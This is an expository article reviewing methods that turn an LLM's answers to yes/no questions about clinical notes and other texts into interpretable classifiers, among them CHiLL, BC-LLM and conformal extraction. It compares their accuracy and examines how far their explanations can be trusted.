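Suppose the question is whether the patient has an enlarged heart. For one report the LLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.42 and "no" 0.48, and for another it gives 0.02 and 0.93. Both binary answers are 0, but the continuous answers are 0.47 and 0.02. With a weight of 2, the first report's answer adds 0.93 to the score and the second's adds 0.04.

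Flan-T5 reads short passages, so the program splits a long note into chunks of up to 512 tokens and uses at most four of them. It asks every question about each chunk and keeps the highest answer to each question. Taking the maximum makes sense for a finding that a doctor mentions once, but less so for "Is this patient normal?", which is also on the list, because one unremarkable chunk can produce a high answer even when the other three are alarming.

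The final classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty that discourages large weights.

### Four tasks

Three of the tasks use MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The classifier predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, whether a patient will die in hospital (from the notes of the first 48 hours), and which of 28 diagnostic labels apply. For these tasks, McInerney and colleagues asked the LLM about the ten most common diagnosis codes. The hospital had already recorded these codes, so the researchers could compare the LLM's answers with them. They also asked whether the patient has a chronic illness and whether the condition is life-threatening.

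The fourth task is to label the text of chest X-ray reports from a related database, MIMIC-CXR, with 12 categories such as fracture and pneumonia. A radiologist among the co-authors wrote 105 questions for it. Anyone can understand some of them ("Does this patient have a pacemaker?"), while others are about signs that only specialists know, such as Kerley B lines.

The table gives AUROCs, averaged over labels when a task has several. TF-IDF is a logistic regression on word counts that gives less weight to words found in many documents. Clinical BERT is a version of BERT trained on medical notes. The researchers then trained it further on each task. "Reference codes" is a logistic regression on the hospital's own codes.

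| Method | Diagnostic labels | Readmission | Death in hospital | X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHiLL, binary answers | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| CHiLL, continuous answers | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Direct classification, Flan-T5-XXL | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |
| Reference codes | 0.798 | 0.645 | 0.697 | – |
| TF-IDF, 100 words | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
| TF-IDF, 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
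| Clinical BERT | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |

Using binary answers instead of probabilities lowered AUROC by between 0.023 (readmission) and 0.088 (death, before rounding). Newer models' probabilities also seem to carry information that a label alone loses. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three recent LLMs to state a probability for each category of a text. When a model labelled a news sentence factual, a higher probability usually meant that more human annotators agreed with the label. The same held for sentences labelled as the writer's opinion, but not for those labelled mixed.

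Continuous answers are harder to correct, though. A radiologist can change a no to a yes, but nobody can say whether the right value for an ambiguous report is 0.47 or 0.6. The decimals may also leak information about the label.

CHiLL did worse than full TF-IDF and BERT on all four tasks. The comparison on X-ray reports is somewhat unfair, because the labels come from CheXpert, a program that looks for the 12 categories in the report's text. The reports often name the category, so a model trained on the words can learn to reproduce the program's labels. CHiLL has to infer "pneumonia" from answers about opacities and fissures. McInerney and colleagues expect this disadvantage to disappear in tasks where the label isn't written in the text.

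But readmission and death are such tasks, and TF-IDF still leads there by nearly 0.07. A more likely reason is that CHiLL used only 12 questions for them. When the researchers limited TF-IDF to 100 words, CHiLL scored slightly higher on every task, though the differences are within the margin of error. They also removed questions at random from the trained X-ray model, and the results suggested that more questions would have helped. While checking reports, the radiologist noticed many useful questions missing from the list.

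In *ClinStructor*, K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) had LLMs write 50 questions about intensive-care patients and answer them in free text, then trained a smaller LLM to predict death from the answers. Their best models reached AUROCs of 0.860 and 0.869, against 0.889 and 0.882 for models trained on the full notes. These results suggest that a long enough questionnaire can preserve most of the useful information in a note. However, the final classifier is an LLM, so it has no weight for each question that a doctor could read.

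The comparison with direct classification has the same flaw as the one in ICE-T, since only CHiLL learned from labels. On X-ray reports, more than half of CHiLL's lead, averaged over the 12 labels, comes from one label, "no finding". Direct classification has an AUROC of 0.230 on that label, so it mostly ranks the reports backwards. Someone with a few labelled reports could notice this and reverse the ranking.

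### Questions that repeat the outcome

The two added questions raised the AUROC for death in hospital from 0.752 to 0.806. "Is the condition life-threatening?" probably accounts for much of the gain, and it comes close to asking for the prediction itself. McInerney and colleagues warn against going further and asking "Is the patient at risk of death?" The answer would predict death well, but it would itself be a forecast that a doctor would need explained. They recommend questions that are related to the outcome but distinct from it, and that a doctor can check against the record. For example, a doctor can check whether the record shows an enlarged heart.

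In *Paging Dr. GPT*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked almost exactly the question this advice rules out. They gave GPT-4o-mini the discharge summaries of 14,011 heart patients and asked it to rate each patient's risk of death, risk of readmission and overall health from 1 to 100. A logistic regression on the three ratings predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.829 for a regression on 70 inputs from the structured records. Combining the ratings with the structured inputs gave 0.886.

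Anderson and colleagues call the method transparent, which is true in the narrow sense that the regression has only three weights for the LLM's ratings. But a doctor learns very little from "high risk because the LLM rated the risk of death at 80". By reading the notes, they found that adding the ratings raised predicted risk most for patients whose notes mentioned palliative care or refusal of treatment. A question about palliative care would have put that reason into the answer vector.

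They had started with specific questions about each organ system, but dropped them because the three general ones predicted equally well. Anyone who chooses questions by accuracy alone may be tempted to do the same. The ratings were also less precise than a 100-point scale suggests, because the rating for risk of death was one of eight round numbers for over 99% of patients.

### Do the weights match the radiologist's judgement?

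The researchers also used the X-ray task to test the explanations. Before seeing any weights, the radiologist marked which of the 105 questions should support each label. The researchers then ranked the questions by their learned weights and compared the ranking with the marks. Precision at 1 is the share of labels whose top-ranked question the radiologist had marked. The agreement AUC is the AUROC of this ranking, with the radiologist's marks as the ground truth.

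| Label | Marked question ranked first | Agreement AUC | Classification AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | yes | 0.62 | 0.906 |
| Enlarged central chest (cardiomediastinum) | yes | 1.00 | 0.764 |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | yes | 0.61 | 0.913 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | no | 0.62 | 0.910 |
| Pneumonia | no | 0.64 | 0.795 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | no | 0.69 | 0.888 |
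| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | yes | 0.84 | 0.911 |
| Fracture | yes | 0.74 | 0.948 |
| Lung lesion | no | 0.80 | 0.862 |
| Lung opacity | no | 0.29 | 0.899 |
| Other pleural disease | no | 0.73 | 0.804 |
| Support devices | no | 0.49 | 0.925 |
| **Average** | **0.42** | **0.67** | **0.877** |

The average agreement AUC of 0.67 is better than chance but not very reassuring. A precision at 1 of 0.42 means that the top-ranked question was a marked one for five of the twelve labels. A random ranking would put a marked question first for about one label, because most questions appear under a single label in the radiologist's list.

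Some of the apparent disagreement may come from the marks, which the researchers say were not exhaustive. The list has only two questions under lung opacity, about blood and fluid in the air sacs. "Does this patient have a hazy opacity?" is listed under pneumonia and lung lesion, although a yes surely supports lung opacity too. If the final classifier ranked that question highly for lung opacity, the test counted this as a mistake.

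However, some of the agreement is almost automatic. McInerney and colleagues left out two labels because they matched a question exactly, but they kept "enlarged heart" as a question for cardiomegaly, which means an enlarged heart. The label with perfect agreement has one marked question, which asks whether the patient has an enlarged cardiomediastinal silhouette.

Agreement with an expert was also a poor indicator of accuracy here. The label with perfect agreement had the lowest AUROC, while lung opacity, which had the worst agreement, had an AUROC of nearly 0.90. A hospital that approved classifiers because their weights looked sensible would have favored the least accurate one.

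Individual cases were more encouraging. In one report, the classifier predicted fluid in the lungs, but CheXpert had not given that label. The radiologist checked the answers that contributed most to the prediction, found that they described the report accurately, reread the report, and concluded that the classifier was right and the label wrong. ICE-T's client hoped to find this kind of error. However, this is a single example, and the researchers picked it because the label looked doubtful.

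### How a wrong answer becomes a wrong reason

Coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries) had one of the largest weights in the readmission model. This made little clinical sense to the researchers, and the diagnosis was not among the top inputs when they trained the same kind of model on the hospital's codes. They suspect that the LLM's answers about it were often wrong, but did not confirm this.

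As an invented example, suppose that atherosclerosis has no effect on readmission, that heart failure raises the risk of readmission from 10% to 40%, and that the extractor wrongly answers yes to the atherosclerosis question for every patient with heart failure.

| Patients | Number | Readmitted | Answer on atherosclerosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atherosclerosis and heart failure | 100 | 40 | yes |
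| Atherosclerosis only | 300 | 30 | yes |
| Heart failure only | 150 | 60 | yes (wrong) |
| Neither | 450 | 45 | no |

With correct answers, 70 of 400 patients with atherosclerosis and 105 of 600 without it return to hospital. Both rates are 17.5%, so a regression on this one question gives it a weight of 0. With the extractor's answers, the rates are 23.6% (130 of 550) and 10% (45 of 450). The odds of returning differ by a factor of 2.8, so the weight becomes 1.02.

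A patient with only atherosclerosis now has a higher predicted risk, and the explanation attributes the increase to a disease that doesn't affect the risk. Correcting an answer can also make a prediction less accurate. If a doctor changes a wrong yes for atherosclerosis to no for a patient with heart failure, the predicted risk falls to 10%, while the real risk is 40%. Asking about heart failure too, if the extractor answers correctly, returns the atherosclerosis weight to 0.

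A weight can be strange even when the extracted answers are right. In the pneumonia model, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) had a negative weight, although it should suggest pneumonia. In the example McInerney and colleagues examined, the extractor had correctly found consolidation, so the fault lay in the final classifier. In the model for collapsed lung tissue, a sign of air around the lung counted against the label when it should have counted in favour. The researchers think this may reflect how radiologists write, because they often don't bother to report collapsed tissue once they have found air around the lung, which is an emergency. If so, the weight is misleading about the disease because it correctly describes what the reports contain. A doctor who sees only the weights can't tell these cases apart.

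Social scientists have measured how often LLM labels distort a regression. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that in 30% to 38% of cases, uncorrected regressions found effects that did not exist, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) re-examines political science datasets, and in one of them using LLM labels reversed the sign of an effect. Both papers report that a sample of human labels can largely correct the estimates. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) offers a correction for survival models that requires only summary figures on the extractor's accuracy.

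These corrections suit a researcher who wants to know whether atherosclerosis itself matters. They are less suitable for a working classifier, which will keep receiving the extractor's answers, including the mistaken ones. In the invented example, the weight of 1.02 is an incorrect measure of how much atherosclerosis matters, but it gives better predictions than a weight of 0 when the classifier has no question about heart failure.

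### Clinical models since CHiLL

Woo, Zighelboim and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Postpartum Hemorrhage Using Clinical Features Extracted With Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison with direct classification than CHiLL or ICE-T. They wanted to predict heavy bleeding after birth from records made before labour. They trained one LLM to predict it directly from the labelled notes of 15,399 deliveries. They used another to extract a fixed list of clinical facts, which they fed into a logistic regression or an ensemble of trees together with the structured records.

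On 4,593 later deliveries, the direct model had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.80, the models with extracted facts 0.76 to 0.78, and models without the notes 0.65 to 0.71. Using readable inputs lowered the AUROC by a few hundredths, even though those classifiers also had the structured records. That loss seems acceptable in exchange for reasons that an obstetrician can check, especially since Woo and colleagues reviewed the extracted facts by hand in 100 charts.

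The weights were mostly plausible. Twins, an earlier caesarean and earlier heavy bleeding all raised the predicted risk. Bleeding during the current pregnancy lowered the predicted risk (odds ratio 0.88), although doctors usually consider it a risk factor. Woo and colleagues suggest that these patients received closer monitoring, or that the notes often described harmless spotting.

The two diabetes answers are odder, because "preexisting diabetes" raised the odds (odds ratio 1.17) while "type 2 diabetes" lowered them (0.84). A woman with type 2 diabetes before pregnancy would presumably get a yes to both, so the contributions would largely offset each other. An explanation that listed only one would be badly misleading.

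In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026) used Llama 4 Scout inside a German hospital's network to read the notes of 2,708 patients with lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer. They measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients for whom the model correctly predicts who dies first. Combining the LLM's answers with tumour stage, age and sex gave a C-index of 0.72 for lung cancer and 0.70 for colon cancer, compared with 0.64 and 0.59 for tumour stage alone.

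In a separate survival regression on the lung patients, a yes to "high-risk status" was associated with a 29% lower rate of death, other answers being equal, which the researchers do not explain. The extractor answered yes for 73% of patients even at the earliest stage, so it is unclear what the question measured. The extractor's average F1 on this and six similar questions was only 0.73 when checked against experts' answers for 50 patients with lung cancer. The researchers also asked the LLM for a survival score, which became one of the most influential inputs and has the same problem as a rating for risk of death.

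Missing information is another source of error. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* describes notes on 2,000 Dutch patients with chest infections. Family doctors had recorded a cough in 75.4% of them and the absence of a cough in 1.4%, and the rest did not mention it. CHiLL's templates allow only yes or no, so an extractor has to treat "no cough" and no mention of a cough the same way, or distinguish them through its probabilities.

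Some systems check the LLM's answers before using them. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children in which a program deletes impossible or out-of-range values before an ensemble of decision trees calculates the risk. This check would catch a temperature of 400 degrees, but not a plausible symptom that the child never had.

### Putting a limit on wrong answers

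A stronger safeguard would be a statistical guarantee. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer one for concepts proposed by an LLM, though they tested it only on images. GPT-3 lists features for each class, such as a bird's eye colour, and an object detector looks for them in each picture and gives each match a confidence. The method keeps every concept with a confidence of at least $1-\lambda$. It chooses $\lambda$ on $N$ images set aside for this purpose, as the smallest value for which the average loss satisfies

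$$\hat{R}(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{N},$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit that the user sets. If new images resemble the ones set aside, the expected loss on a new image is then at most $\alpha$.

What this guarantees depends on the loss. Li and Huai use three losses, which measure how well the kept concepts match the image compared with concepts from other classes, how well they cover the class's full list, and how varied they are. None measures whether a concept is in the image. By their formulas, adding a concept never increases any of the three losses, even if the concept is false. The guarantee therefore ensures that the set is rich enough, but a doctor could not use it to decide whether to believe a particular answer. Accuracy on bird species was 75.5%, slightly higher than the 74.4% achieved by the better of two earlier methods.

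Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, aim to limit the share of accepted extractions that are wrong, which matters more to a clinic. They had GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick extract findings from 100 reports in MIMIC-CXR, the source of CHiLL's X-ray task, and compared them with doctors' annotations. Each extraction has a confidence score based on its token probabilities. They use half of the extractions to find the lowest threshold that keeps the share of wrong extractions among those above it within the target. Extractions below the threshold go to a person.

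Both models were overconfident on these reports. With a target of 10% errors, the method rejected 19.6% of Llama's extractions and 59.3% of GPT-4.1's. The two models extracted findings about equally well, but Llama's confidence was better at separating correct extractions from incorrect ones. With a target of 5%, the method rejected everything. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of finding, it also rejected every finding that a model had marked as uncertain, such as those a radiologist "cannot exclude". At similar rejection rates, a radiologist using a 105-question list would have to check about 20 answers per report with Llama and about 60 with GPT-4.1.

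Even then, about 12% of GPT-4.1's accepted extractions and 13% of Llama's were wrong, both above the target. The limit is guaranteed only on average over many possible calibration samples, so with only 100 reports the excess could be due to chance, although a hospital would also have only one calibration sample.

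## Questions proposed by the model and selected from data

CHiLL depended on a radiologist to write 105 questions. ICE-T needed no expert, but it used the first four questions that GPT-4 returned, even if they were odd. Another option is to have an LLM write more questions than necessary and use labelled data to select which ones to keep. This may produce better questions, but it creates a problem for explanations because several sets of questions can predict about equally well, and the reasons someone receives then depend on which set the program happened to keep.

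### Questions from 21 examples

In *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction*, Urrutia, Buc and Barriere (2023) tried this on two tasks, using a method they call Natural Language Learned Features. The first task is to spot incoherent answers that fourth-grade pupils typed, in Spanish, to open-ended maths questions. The second is to decide from a scientific paper's abstract whether the paper belongs in a literature review on agroecology (ecological farming) and climate change.

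1. ChatGPT reads 21 training examples and writes five yes/no questions for each.
2. People group similar questions and reword each group as one general question. This leaves 10 questions for the maths answers and 13 for the abstracts.
3. ChatGPT answers these questions for a tenth of the training examples, and a small BERT model learns to reproduce its answers. BERT receives the question together with the text, so it can also answer questions that were not in its training data.
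4. The researchers use this ability to expand the lists to 66 and 109 questions. They add ChatGPT's original wordings, paraphrases and questions of their own.
5. A genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates subsets of questions and keeps the best performers, selects from the list. It runs on 15 different parts of the training data, and an input survives if at least a third of the runs select it.
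6. A decision tree with at most five levels makes the decision.

ChatGPT is only the teacher model. The extractor in the finished classifier is the small BERT, which has about a thousandth of ChatGPT's parameters and needs much less compute to run.

The 21 example abstracts influenced the lists of questions. One question is "Does the abstract evaluate rubber-leguminous shrub systems?", presumably because one of the abstracts did. Four others ask, with different verbs, whether the abstract mentions limitations, challenges and potential risks. The answers to these four should be almost identical, so which of them is selected depends largely on chance.

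### One path through the tree

A decision tree explains a decision by the path that leads to it. For the abstracts, the first split uses the question "Does the abstract address the relationship between agroecological practices and climate change?", which only roughly separates the relevant papers from the others. On one branch, a further split checks whether the abstract contains a word beginning with "convent". Of the abstracts that do, 158 belong in the review and 28 don't. The explanation for such a paper is that BERT's answer to the first question put it on that branch, that its abstract contains such a word, and that 85% of the papers on the same path were relevant.

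A reader can check the second step by searching the abstract, but that step isn't a reason to include a paper. The word is probably "conventional", which is common in studies comparing ecological and ordinary farming. The first step would be a good reason, but it is less reliable. An expert answered questions about 100 examples from this task, and BERT's answers matched the expert's in 68% of cases, compared with 78% for ChatGPT. BERT answered yes far too often. Only 60% of its yes answers were right, and it answered yes in 57% of the cases where the expert answered no. By these figures, always answering no would have been right about 53% of the time.

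The answers are also as awkward to correct as CHiLL's continuous ones, because BERT produces a yes number and a no number for each question, and the tree compares one of them with a threshold.

### What the questions are worth

The tree can also use what Urrutia and colleagues call expert features. For the abstracts, these are keywords and word beginnings such as "convent". For the maths answers, they are mostly surface measurements, such as answer length, the share of vowels or the frequency of the letter k. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. For the maths task, F1 measures how well a classifier finds incoherent answers, and for the abstracts it is the average over both classes.

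| Classifier | Incoherent maths answers | Relevant abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, questions only | 55.56 | 62.25 |
| Tree, expert features only | 73.77 | 64.95 |
| Tree, questions and expert features | 78.09 | 67.75 |
| Tree, word counts only | 14.97 | 65.15 |
| BERT trained on the labels | 67.08 | 67.72 |
| ChatGPT, direct, no examples | 31.33 | 35.23 |
| ChatGPT, direct, best prompt with four examples | 62.17 | 62.72 |
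| The same answer every time | about 33 | about 33 |

With questions alone, the tree does worse than expert features on both tasks. On the abstracts, it also does worse than a tree that counts words. That gap is roughly a dozen of the about 400 abstracts in the test set, so it could be chance. Still, a method that uses two language models and a genetic algorithm should clearly beat word counts. ChatGPT does as well or better when it classifies the texts directly, if the prompt contains four examples.

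The questions are more useful as a supplement. Of the 677 maths answers in the test set, 136 are incoherent. The published scores imply that the tree found 60 of these with questions alone and raised 20 false alarms. With expert features it found 90 and raised 18 false alarms, and with both it found 98 and raised 17. So adding the questions helped to find eight more incoherent answers, but most of the tree's success comes from expert features such as the share of vowels, which presumably catch pupils who typed nonsense.

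Urrutia and colleagues acknowledge that the results from questions alone were "not exceptional" and suspect that the small BERT answered too many questions wrongly. This explanation is plausible for the abstracts but less convincing for the maths task, where BERT reproduced about 94% of ChatGPT's answers and the tree still scored only 55.56. Either the questions were poor or ChatGPT's answers were wrong, and no expert checked those answers for this task.

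A similar approach did better when an LLM answered the questions itself. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) showed 40 rows of each dataset to GPT-4o and had it propose features. A smaller LLM then computed those features for every text. They report that features computed by an LLM predicted about as well as SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, with far fewer inputs. They also report that people considered most of the proposed features relevant.

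### Pruning a long list or extending a short one

In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 674 questions for their method, QA-Emb, which they used to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. A regression that penalises extra inputs shortened the list, and for one listener 29 questions predicted slightly better than an established set of 985 word-based features (a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118). A list of 29 questions is short enough to read easily, but selecting them required the extractor to answer all 674 for every passage.

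Text Bottleneck Models (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) avoid this by building the list gradually. An LLM reads texts that the current classifier gets wrong and proposes another question that might help, much as in the credit-risk method described in the next section. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, object that an LLM can read only a few of the mistakes at once, so its proposals tend to be poor. They tested a method of this kind on hospital readmissions, where it had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.60 for the hospital's existing model, which does not read the notes.

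That evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who ran their own implementation of the method and have a competing one, BC-LLM. The result also depends heavily on the LLM. On a bird-identification task, the method got 54% of images right with GPT-4o-mini and 64% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, while BC-LLM got 68% and 67%, respectively.

### How BC-LLM replaces a question

BC-LLM keeps the number of questions fixed and replaces them one at a time. An LLM first lists key phrases for each patient's notes, such as "chronic kidney disease", and uses the most predictive ones to write an initial set of, say, four questions. Each round of replacement has five steps.

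1. The program removes one of the four questions.
2. It randomly divides the patients into two halves. On the first half, it fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the three remaining answers and the key phrases. Phrases with large weights indicate what the three questions miss.
3. The LLM receives the top phrases and writes about ten candidate questions. If kidney problems are near the top, it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" It also estimates how probable it is that each candidate belongs in the set.
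4. The extractor answers the candidates for every patient.
5. The program compares the old and new sets on the second half of the patients, and accepts or rejects the replacement.

In the simplest version, with one candidate, the program accepts it with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p(\text{outcomes in the second half} \mid \text{new set, first half})}{p(\text{outcomes in the second half} \mid \text{old set, first half})}\right).$$

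Each probability is an average over all the regression weights that are plausible given the first half. The program always accepts a new set that makes the outcomes in the second half more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable. Suppose there are 500 patients in the second half and the new set makes each outcome 1% less probable. The ratio is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, so the program almost never accepts. If each outcome is only 0.1% less probable, the ratio is 0.61, and the program accepts more often than not.

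The program sometimes accepts a worse set because the aim is to find out which sets the data support and how strongly. A search that accepted only improvements would end with one set and would not show how well the data support the others. The rule above is a standard statistical technique called the Metropolis algorithm, and it makes the program visit each set in proportion to its probability given the data. The version with ten candidates picks one according to its fit and the LLM's estimate, then adjusts the acceptance probability to account for that choice.

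The LLM is given a summary of outcomes because most of its proposals would otherwise be irrelevant. The summary covers only half the outcomes because proposals based on all of them would already reflect the evidence that the acceptance test uses. In theory the ratio would then always be 1, and the program could never reject the LLM's proposals.

BC-LLM needs answers to about 200 questions for every patient, because four questions and five passes make 20 rounds, each with ten candidate questions. Feng and colleagues contrast it with methods that need answers to hundreds of questions written in advance, but the difference in the number of answers is smaller than this contrast implies. BC-LLM reduces the LLM's work mainly by putting ten questions into one prompt.

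### Reading the posterior

The program records the current set after each round. The recorded sets approximate the posterior, which is the probability of each possible set given the data. The fraction of recorded sets that contain a question estimates the probability that it belongs among the four. The final prediction averages the predictions from the recorded sets.

In the readmission study, Feng and colleagues published the shares of these ten questions about what the notes mention.

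| Question | Share of recorded sets |
|---|---|
| History of drug use | 0.76 |
| Complex medical history | 0.59 |
| Hypertension | 0.47 |
| Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction (a weak pump) | 0.47 |
| Uncontrolled diabetes | 0.41 |
| History of frequent hospital admissions | 0.29 |
| Follow-up appointments scheduled | 0.29 |
| Several medications prescribed | 0.12 |
| Stable at discharge | 0.12 |
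| Substance dependence | 0.06 |

These shares are rough. All ten match multiples of 1/17 (for example, 13/17 is 0.76), so they presumably come from only 17 recorded sets. Consecutive sets also have at least three of their four questions in common, which makes them much less informative than 17 independent sets. The paper recommends about ten passes through the questions to learn which ones matter, but its experiments used five.

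### The readmission study

A hospital already had a model that used laboratory values and similar data to predict which heart failure patients would return. Its data science team wanted to know whether the clinical notes contained useful information that the model lacked. BC-LLM learned from 1,000 patients, combining the model's risk prediction with the answers to four questions about the notes, and then made predictions for another 500.

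AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.64. Feng and colleagues call this substantially better, but the 95% interval for 0.64 is 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement could be due to chance. That interval also overlaps with those of two other ways of adding questions, which both scored 0.59. Even 0.64 is modest, given that guessing scores 0.5.

The researchers also asked four clinicians to rate about two dozen questions and laboratory measurements from 1 (low relevance to readmission) to 3 (high). The clinicians did not know which method had produced which item. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, and no other method's items averaged more than 2.1. When the clinicians learned where the questions came from, they said some pointed to steps the hospital could take, such as making sure patients have a follow-up appointment. They also noted that the structured records rarely document substance dependence.

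This is good evidence that the questions are sensible. But the clinicians rated only the questions, without seeing the weights or any patient's explanation. A relevant question with a weight in the wrong direction would have received the same rating. The postpartum study may have had such a weight, since bleeding during pregnancy lowered the predicted risk. The ratings therefore show how plausible the inputs are, but not whether a doctor would accept the reasons given for a particular patient.

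### Equal accuracy, different reasons

The shares in the table matter for explanations because most of the questions appear in fewer than half the recorded sets. Suppose a hospital wants a classifier with just one question, and the patients are as follows.

| Uncontrolled diabetes | Hypertension | Patients | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 200 | 60 |
| yes | no | 100 | 20 |
| no | yes | 100 | 20 |
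| no | no | 600 | 60 |

A classifier based on a question about diabetes predicts a risk of 26.7% after a yes (80 of 300) and 11.4% after a no (80 of 700). A classifier based on a question about hypertension predicts the same two risks and fits the data equally well. For a patient with both conditions, both classifiers predict 26.7%, but one explanation attributes the risk to diabetes and the other to hypertension. For a patient with only diabetes, the first classifier predicts 26.7% and the second predicts 11.4%, while the real rate is 20%.

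BC-LLM would keep switching between these questions, and each would appear in about half of the recorded sets. Averaging the two predictions gives 19% for the patient with only diabetes, which is close to the real rate. The average predicts better than either set but is harder to explain. If the program averages the scores before turning them into probabilities, the contributions average too, so diabetes adds 0.52 instead of 1.04. That explanation is exact, but it has to list every question in every recorded set. In the readmission study, explaining a nominally four-question classifier this way would mean listing at least ten questions.

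A classifier with both questions would avoid the conflict in this example. So the problem comes partly from wanting a short list, which doesn't have room for every good question.

Feng and colleagues observed this competition in an experiment where they knew the right answer. They used five questions, about alcohol, smoking, drugs, unemployment and retirement, to generate artificial outcomes for real clinical notes. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted about as well as a classifier given the true questions, but the question sets it recorded contained many versions of the smoking question that were indistinguishable on this data. The researchers consider this uncertainty appropriate. It does little harm when the versions are near-synonyms, because a patient hardly cares whether the reason is "smokes" or "has a history of smoking".

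However, the experiment may overstate how well the method finds the right questions. The researchers counted a question as correct if its answers correlated above 0.5 with those of a true question, although they also checked the matches by hand. If half the answers to each question are yes, two questions with a correlation of 0.5 get different answers for a quarter of patients.

The paper also proves that BC-LLM finds the best set as the amount of data grows, even if the LLM's estimates are poor. The proof assumes that the LLM has at least a minimum chance of proposing the right questions. It also assumes that one set is better than all the others by a fixed margin, which rules out a tie like the one between diabetes and hypertension. If the margin is small, a hospital may never have enough patients to identify the best set.

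### Comparing texts in pairs

A newer method finds questions by comparing texts. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) give an LLM two texts at a time and ask how they differ and which one is stronger in each respect. A second LLM call groups the replies into a shared list of features. A statistical model then estimates each text's score on each feature.

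The model uses both the features the LLM mentions and those it omits. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two texts' scores on one feature. The LLM mentions the feature with probability $\sigma(\ln(2\cosh\Delta)+\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the heart clinic's regression and $\gamma$ measures how readily the LLM mentions this feature. If it does, it names the first text as stronger with probability $\sigma(\Delta+\beta)$, where $\beta$ corrects for a preference for whichever text comes first. With $\gamma=-3$, for example, the LLM mentions the feature 9% of the time when the texts' scores are equal and 27% of the time when they differ by 2. If the LLM doesn't mention a feature, that is therefore weak evidence that the texts are similar in that respect.

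The researchers tested this on 200 artificial cover letters in which they had planted 16 relevant features, such as years of experience. The pairwise method recovered all 16 and cost $3.45. GPT-5.4, given all the letters in a single request, found 13 and cost $0.26. The difference in cost hardly matters at this scale. The test was favourable, though, because the planted features were almost uncorrelated. Real patients' illnesses tend to occur together, which makes questions about them hard to tell apart.

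The second test used real debates from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The classifier has to pick the successful reply from a pair, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For every feature set in this table, an LLM scored the replies and a logistic regression was used to choose between them.

| Features | Number | Accuracy on 800 pairs (95% interval) |
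|---|---|---|
| From pairwise comparisons | 29 | 62.6% (59.4–66.0) |
| From pairwise comparisons, reliable ones only | 16 | 62.1% (58.9–65.5) |
| Proposed by an LLM that saw no debates | 16 | 61.3% (58.0–64.6) |
| Proposed by an LLM that saw a sample | 42 | 59.9% (56.5–63.3) |

The four sets predict about equally well, including the one that an LLM wrote from a short description of the task. Yet they describe the replies quite differently. By the researchers' estimate, 16 features from the pairwise comparisons measure six to eight independent qualities, while the 16 proposed without data measure only about four. Someone who wanted to know why a reply had failed could get a different account from each list, and the accuracies would give little reason to prefer one. (The sample-based list does come out behind when Arnaudo and colleagues compare random subsets of equal size.)

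None of the lists explains much about which reply wins. Word count alone predicts the winner in 59.3% of pairs, and the best list gets only 27 more of the 800 pairs right. The LLM did worse when it classified the pairs directly, picking the successful reply in 56.9% of them, but it had no labelled examples.

The features are also harder to check than answers to yes/no questions, such as whether a radiology report mentions a pacemaker. They include "concrete illustrations", "conceptual clarification" and "confrontational tone", and each reply gets a score from 0 to 10 or a position relative to other replies. Two readers may well disagree about whether a reply deserves a 6 or an 8 for conceptual clarification.

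### Fewer questions for the reader

When the competing questions are near-synonyms, a broader question can stand for all of them. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) arrange questions in levels for this purpose. They repeatedly split 6.8 million texts into smaller clusters, and an LLM writes questions that distinguish each cluster from the others. The most specific level has 13,914 questions, and the level above has 3,462. A language model trained to recognise logical implication then links each specific question to the broader question whose yes answer follows most clearly from a yes to the specific one. The system computes with the answers to the specific questions but shows readers the broader ones.

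In the readmission study, "history of drug use" and "substance dependence" could both appear as "substance use", and the many smoking questions in the simulation could become one question. Combining questions this way would not help with hypertension and diabetes, because they are different reasons and a label covering both would have to be as vague as "chronic illness".

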